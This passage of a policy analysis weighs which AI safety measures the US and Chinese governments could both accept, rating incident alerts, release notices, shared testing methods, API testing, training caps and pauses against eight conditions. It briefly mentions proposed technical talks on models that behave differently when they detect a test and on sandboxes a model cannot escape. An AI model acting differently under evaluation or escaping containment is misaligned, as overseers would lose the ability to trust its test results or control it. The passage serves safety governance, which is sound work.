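| Moderate | dangerous capabilities, weak cybersecurity, bias, decisions nobody can explain, failure in unusual conditions | testing models, attacking them to find flaws, outside audits, registration or licensing, watermarks |
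| Weak | privacy | disclosing information, limiting data or computing power, formal risk assessments, liability, pilot schemes |

Both countries wanted developers to test models before release, but they tested for different things. American documents focused on how much a model would help someone make a weapon, compared with what they could already find on the internet. A Chinese state think tank also tested models on hazardous chemicals, but it classed the subject as forbidden content, alongside gambling and pornography.

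Several of the measures under discussion concern subjects on which agreement is weak. Advance notice of a release or a training run is a form of disclosure, and a cap on training limits computing power. The study therefore gives supporters of a cap little evidence of common ground. Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the governments discuss tests for dangerous capabilities and ways to keep powerful models from non-state actors. They would leave computing thresholds and model registration to Track II dialogues.

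The study's evidence is lopsided. The American executive branch supplied 161 of the 189 American passages, or 85%, and many came from a 2023 order by President Biden that Trump has since rescinded. Chinese companies supplied 48% of the Chinese passages. To some extent, then, the study compares a former president's policy with what Chinese companies wrote about AI. *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* (Siddiqui, Loke and colleagues, 2025), the policy version of the study, also set aside topics that were too sensitive or linked to existing tensions, so it can't show whether the governments could agree on those.

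Chinese policy has changed since 2024. According to Asia Society, the September 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework explicitly covers loss of control and the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The American executive order of June 2026 concentrates on hacking. On weapons, China may have moved closer to the earlier American position as American policy narrowed.

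### Where experts would start

Xiao's first priority is preventing misuse by non-state actors. To that end, she suggests that the two governments identify kinds of critical infrastructure to protect and explore voluntary "negative lists" of AI-enabled cyber activities that neither would accept. She also wants a joint technical group to meet regularly about malfunctioning models, and thinks that AI's effects on children and jobs may be the least politically sensitive subject. Talks on that subject might create goodwill but would do little to prevent accidents with frontier models.

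Other Chinese experts would start with different measures. Sun, in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, would first encourage Britain, France and Russia to adopt the 2024 nuclear statement, then extend human control to other strategic systems. According to aisafetychina, Cai Cuihong would add deepfake detection methods to the exchange of incident reports and testing methods.

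American experts have named many of the same subjects. At a Brookings Institution event in October, Kyle Chan proposed "selective sharing", in which the governments would first share limited information about incidents, some of it already public, and then negotiate what each must disclose. Matt Sheehan wanted technical talks on testing for loss of control, models that behave differently when they detect a test, and building sandboxes that a model cannot escape. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought arms control was the wrong framework for now because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data to negotiate it. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) reports that he preferred standards and guidelines.

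Both sides' lists include incidents, testing methods and misuse by non-state actors. None of these experts would start with a cap or a pause. But they all favour some kind of dialogue, and some have spent years in the same unofficial meetings. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence of what the two governments would accept than if they had reached it separately.

### Eight conditions

These experts' preferences, together with the objections from critics in both capitals, suggest eight conditions for a measure that both governments could accept:

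1. The duties are equal.
2. The benefit does not depend on trust.
3. Each side gives up little secret information.
4. The measure improves safety more than capability.
5. It does not fix who is ahead.
6. Either side can withdraw easily.
7. Each side has an institution able to carry it out.
8. The measure stays separate from trade disputes.

Equality matters especially to Chinese experts. In an essay published by Fudan University, Cai rejects a process in which one side writes the standards and the other submits to inspection. But the same duty can burden one country more than the other. American companies already publish more about new risks than Chinese ones do, so a duty to report incidents would require a bigger change in China.

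A measure does not depend on trust if a government would want it even while doubting the other's sincerity. Former US officials told Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, that talks would give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. But Beijing would have to reveal that information, which makes the third condition, on secrets, harder to meet than it looks. IAPS's *Topics for Track IIs* warns that even unofficial talks might spread knowledge about building dangerous systems or accidentally reveal a country's capabilities.

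The United States has shared safety technology with a rival before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonations (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*). Both countries wanted fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing sensitive details of the weapons.

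AI safety techniques are often hard to separate from the technology they make safer. Sheehan suggests that if a technique would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. The principle is sound, but nobody can measure safety in percentages. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of a model's answers to guide its training and can improve both safety and performance. Developers would probably disagree about which improved more.

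A government risks less by joining an arrangement it can easily leave. If each country does its safety work for its own reasons, as MacCarthy and Schonander want, either can stop an exchange without breaking a treaty.

The institutions are weak in both countries. According to Asia Society, the White House pushed out the new head of CAISI after four days in April 2026. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations while they implemented the new executive order. CnAISDA does not test models itself, although several of its members do. Xiao would therefore start with named emergency contacts at the relevant agencies and build larger institutions later.

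Separation from trade may be the condition the present dialogue meets least well. Kimmel, like other advocates of small steps, would keep chip controls out of the AI talks, as Bessent did in September. But the dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations that Bessent leads, and his Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, also handles trade with the United States. China Daily described their September exchange on AI as part of consultations on economic and trade issues. A quarrel over tariffs could therefore use up the time and goodwill of the officials who are supposed to discuss AI.

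### Where the conditions conflict

Easy withdrawal conflicts most directly with lasting restraint. A government gains little from a rival's promise to stop training if the rival can resume the next day. The right to leave at once would also favour the United States, which has more chips and could finish a large training run much sooner. China would therefore have reason to ask for several months' notice before either side left, and the United States would have reason to refuse.

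Limits that apply equally to both countries can still favor one of them. A pause would keep Chinese models behind American ones, which China would resent. A cap on the size of training runs would restrict American companies first, because they have more computing power, and American officials would see it as giving up an advantage. The governments could negotiate a different limit for each country, but then their obligations would no longer be equal.

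Protecting secrets can make an exchange less useful. Chan suggests starting with public incidents. This is safe because each government reveals almost nothing, but each also learns little that it could not have read in the news. Such a start is useful as practice with definitions and procedures.

If technical agencies ran the talks separately from trade negotiations, a tariff dispute would be less likely to interrupt their work, but officials would lose Bessent's direct access to Trump. MacCarthy and Schonander propose pairing senior officials with technical experts, which seems the best compromise.

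### Seven measures against the conditions

In this table, "yes" means a measure largely meets the condition today, "partly" means it meets it with significant exceptions, and "no" means it would need major changes to meet it. The ratings are judgements, based on the assumption that each measure applies to both countries.

| Measure | Equal duties | Benefit without trust | Few secrets given up | More safety than capability | Ranking left open | Easy withdrawal | Institution ready | Separate from trade |
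|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | yes | yes | partly | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| Release notices | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| Comparing testing methods | yes | yes | partly | partly | yes | yes | partly | yes |
| Reciprocal API testing | partly | partly | no | partly | yes | yes | no | no |
| Notice of training runs | partly | partly | no | yes | yes | yes | no | partly |
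| Cap on training | partly | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |
| Pause | partly | no | no | yes | no | no | no | no |

Counting the table's entries would be misleading, because one "no" can be enough to stop a measure. The table also doesn't show whether anyone in power wants the measure. Release notices score best, since they mostly contain facts that the developer is about to announce anyway, but neither government has publicly asked for them. Comparing testing methods scores slightly worse, but Bessent has proposed it and Chinese experts such as Xiao and Cai support it. The two governments will probably agree on that first.

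Incident alerts are rated only "partly" on secrets because they can reveal a weakness the developer has not yet fixed, even if the sender leaves out technical details. The presidents have already agreed to set up a channel, so the main remaining obstacle is making someone responsible for answering the messages.

A measure can also be acceptable because it does nothing. Kimmel notes that both governments may want to talk without acting, perhaps to look responsible or to add an achievement to a summit document. Governments can guard against this by choosing duties with a visible result, such as a reply to an alert within an hour.

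### Why API testing is harder than exchanging methods

Once under way, API testing would require less trust in the other side's honesty than exchanging methods, but a developer would first have to expose a valuable model. When governments exchange methods, each decides what to describe and can try the other's suggestions on its own models right away. If a method doesn't work, the recipient has lost only some time.

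Bucknall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about joint work in general, judging that research on verification and shared protocols is easier for rivals than shared infrastructure or evaluations. Protocols largely record what both sides already know, so neither has to open its systems to the other.

Reciprocal access would also benefit China more than the United States, because the leading American models are closed while CAISI can already download many of China's best. If China starts keeping its most capable models closed, this imbalance will shrink and American officials may have more reason to want an agreement.

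American politics is another obstacle. MacCarthy and Schonander quote the consultant Paul Triolo as saying that giving Chinese institutions the latest American models is now "politically radioactive", and they would keep the subject off the agenda. Chinese researchers reasonably argue that they cannot assess a model's safety without access to it, but Asia Society observes that officials in Washington can easily mistake this for a request for American technology.

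Finding an acceptable Chinese tester would also be difficult. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a member of CnAISDA, is on the US Entity List, which restricts exports to the foreign organisations it names. An American company would need legal clearance before working with the academy, which would bring export controls back into the talks. Exchanging general, unclassified methods avoids most of these problems.

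A useful step between the two would be for American and Chinese testers to agree on a test, run it separately on the same open-weight model and compare their results. Neither side would reveal a private model, but each would find out whether the other could test competently. If the results differed, the testers could look for the reason together. The first test might address one of Sheehan's questions, such as how to tell whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

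If direct access ever became acceptable, the Open Skies Treaty would offer a model for limiting it. Its members could fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, but only with certified sensors of an agreed resolution. An agreement on API access could similarly set how many queries testers may make and which subjects they may explore.

### Notice of training runs, caps and pauses

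Notice of a training run would give a much earlier warning than notice of a release, but it would also reveal more. The US government could roughly estimate from the size of a run how many chips a company has, and Chinese companies may not want to share that with a government that prosecutes chip smuggling. The US government would also have trouble providing the same notice. Biden's order required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but Trump rescinded it, so Washington would be promising China information that it no longer demands from American companies.

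The governments could make these notices more acceptable by reporting only the number of large runs completed in the past year. This would reveal few secrets, but the notices would arrive too late to warn anyone about a particular run. Annual totals would mainly show whether development was speeding up, which the governments would need to know before discussing a slower pace.

A cap and a pause have the same rating, but they would meet different resistance. A cap set well above today's largest training runs would not require any company to stop at first, and governments could sign it before deciding whether to lower it. American companies would probably reach it sooner, so most of the resistance would come from Washington. Both governments would resist a pause, since American companies would have to leave some of their computing power unused and Chinese companies would have to stop while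 still behind. But a cap high enough to sign easily would do little about the models that companies are training now.
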